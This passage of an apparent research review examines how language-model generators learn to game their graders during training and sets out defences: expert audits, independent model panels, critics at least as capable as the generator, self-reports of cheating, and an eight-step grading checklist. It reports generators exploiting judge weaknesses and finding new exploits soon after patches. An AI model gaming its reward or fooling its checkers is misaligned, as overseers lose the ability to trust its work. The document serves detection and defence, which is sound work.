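The guarantee holds only if the audits cover the wrong answers the model produces, or at least move the adjustment in the right direction. That was easy in this experiment because one shortcut worked on every question and the audits were always right. Errors vary far more in essays or research reports, and auditing a quarter of those would be expensive.

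#### A panel that never gives rewards

When experts can't check enough answers, a panel of stronger models can provide a cheaper but less certain check. Mahmoud and colleagues used three frontier models, which agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as experts agree with each other. The panel's judgments never affect the reward, so the generator isn't trained to score well with the panel.

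Testing the judge only once, before training, would have made the problem look much less serious than this panel did. On the untrained generator's medical answers, the weak judge wrongly gave credit in only about 10% of its verdicts, but by the end of training most newly earned credits were wrong.

The panel should also compare answers without using the grading criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues did this and found that even training with the strong judge had made answers less accurate and less concise. Under 9% of the criteria's weight penalized errors or other faults, so a panel that only applied the criteria more carefully would have missed these declines.

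Models may share weaknesses even when they come from different developers, so a panel can't fully replace human audits.

#### A critic that keeps up

A critic also needs checking, because it can become useless while still scoring well on its own test. In *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026), a generator imitates the written reasoning of a family of models, and a critic tries to tell the imitations from the real thing. At first the critic was smaller than the generator, and within a few hundred steps it had learned shortcuts. It still did well on held-out examples but gave the generator nothing to learn from. Wang then used a critic at least as large as the generator and trained the two together for five rounds.

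Wang reports the failure only briefly, without figures, and the critic judged whether reasoning looked genuine, not whether it was correct. In another result from the same system, a separate judge gave genuine reasoning an average authenticity score of 0.66, but gave 0.82 to imitations that the critic had picked as the best of four. The model producing the imitations had probably learned to write what the judge scores highly.

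### Can patching keep up?

Most of these measures find a weakness and fix it. One objection is that this can't keep pace with more capable models. Training rewards the generator for gaming its grader, and each fix blocks one way of doing so while leaving others open. Longer and more open-ended tasks offer more ways to game the grader, and stronger models search through them faster. Training the grader against the generator doesn't fully solve the problem, because the generator has an endless supply of rewards to learn from, while the grader learns what people want from a limited number of human judgments.

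The alternative on offer resembles a court system, with several partly independent ways for problems to come to light:

- The generator can appeal if a task is impossible, for example because a necessary file is missing. It must supply evidence and state the probability that the appeal will succeed. Its penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the result, so claiming 90% and losing costs 0.81, while claiming 30% costs only 0.09.
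- After each task, the generator reports any cheating. It earns a separate reward for an accurate report, which doesn't affect the reward for the task.
- The grader looks for cheating on its own and keeps an archive of earlier tricks. A stronger checker settles disagreements between the grader and the generator's report.
- The stronger checker also audits some cases at random where both found nothing wrong, since both may have missed the same trick. People decide the hardest cases.

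The parts of this design could fail together. A generator that fools the strongest checker will still be rewarded, and each new report or appeal gives it something else to manipulate.

There is evidence for the objection. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first pattern that a generator had exploited, another took its place, and the exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later than before. Still, a developer only has to fix enough flaws that honest work remains the easier way to earn reward throughout training. Fixing an error that many questions share should come before fixing several that each affect one. In the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues, the number of problems on which the grader accepted the same wrong answer explained 43% of the variation in how strongly training shifted the model towards wrong answers, while the grader's overall rate of wrongly accepted answers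 explained 12%.

The best reply to the objection is that patches can use new information. Moya and colleagues' proof supports the claim that a grader can't correct itself from its own rewards, but their experiment shows that audits can supply the missing information. The court-like design also depends on random audits and human decisions. Patching can probably keep up only if people or trusted checks provide new evidence about correctness throughout training, and nobody knows how much evidence stronger models would require.

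### A checklist for grading research reports

Suppose a developer is training a model to write research reports. A critic names each report's most serious fault in at most 150 words. Kenton and colleagues found that this limit could keep a critic from winning just by writing more. A judge then accepts or rejects the report. The figures below are invented.

1. **Check that the critic helps.** Experts label 100 sound reports and 100 flawed ones. The quantity to measure is J, the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for the two groups. If the judge accepts 90 sound and 50 flawed reports on its own, J is 0.40. If it accepts 85 and 25 with critiques, J is 0.60. The developer should also record the critic's own verdicts, because a critic that is no better than the judge is unlikely to help.

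2. **Check the ranking.** The developer takes 100 sound reports and makes a worse copy of each, with padding or a claim that goes beyond its source. The quantity is selection error, with ties counting as half. If the grader prefers the worse copy 15 times and ties 10 times, the selection error is 0.20.

3. **Look for likely exploits.** The developer samples 1,000 reports from the untrained generator and measures the exposure of each suspected trick. Suppose 3% of reports cite a real paper that doesn't support the claim, and the judge accepts 70% of these. With 256 reports per step, the exposure is 5.4. Invented quotations that appear in 0.2% of reports and pass 90% of the time have an exposure of 0.5, so the unsupported citations need fixing first. The same calculation for the critic's false objections shows which ones the judge should learn to reject.

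4. **Attack the whole grader.** A copy of the generator tries to get reports containing a known false claim past both the critic and the judge. The quantity is its success rate, before and after repairs. If repairs cut it from 30% to 8%, the developer should repeat step 1 to make sure the judge hasn't begun rejecting more sound reports, then attack again with a stronger model.

5. **Audit reports during training.** Every 50 steps, experts check a random sample. The quantities are the share of accepted reports that are flawed and the judge's MCC. Small samples miss rare problems. If 1% of accepted reports contain a serious flaw, 100 checks will find none 37% of the time, and 300 checks will find none 5% of the time.

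6. **Ask a separate panel.** Three strong models from different developers grade a sample without affecting rewards. The quantity is the share of newly earned credits that all three reject. They should also compare reports from the current and untrained generators without seeing the criteria. If they increasingly prefer the untrained generator, the criteria are rewarding the wrong things.

7. **Test the critic on new reports.** The experts' audits from step 5 give the critic's current hit rate and false alarm rate. If the hit rate falls from 70% to 50%, the generator has probably learned to make mistakes that the critic overlooks. The developer can then train the critic further or replace it with one at least as capable as the generator.

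8. **Set a stopping rule in advance.** The quantity is the share of all audited reports that experts judge sound, whatever the grader decided. If it falls by more than sampling error in two audits in a row, the developer goes back to the last good version, even if the reward is still rising.
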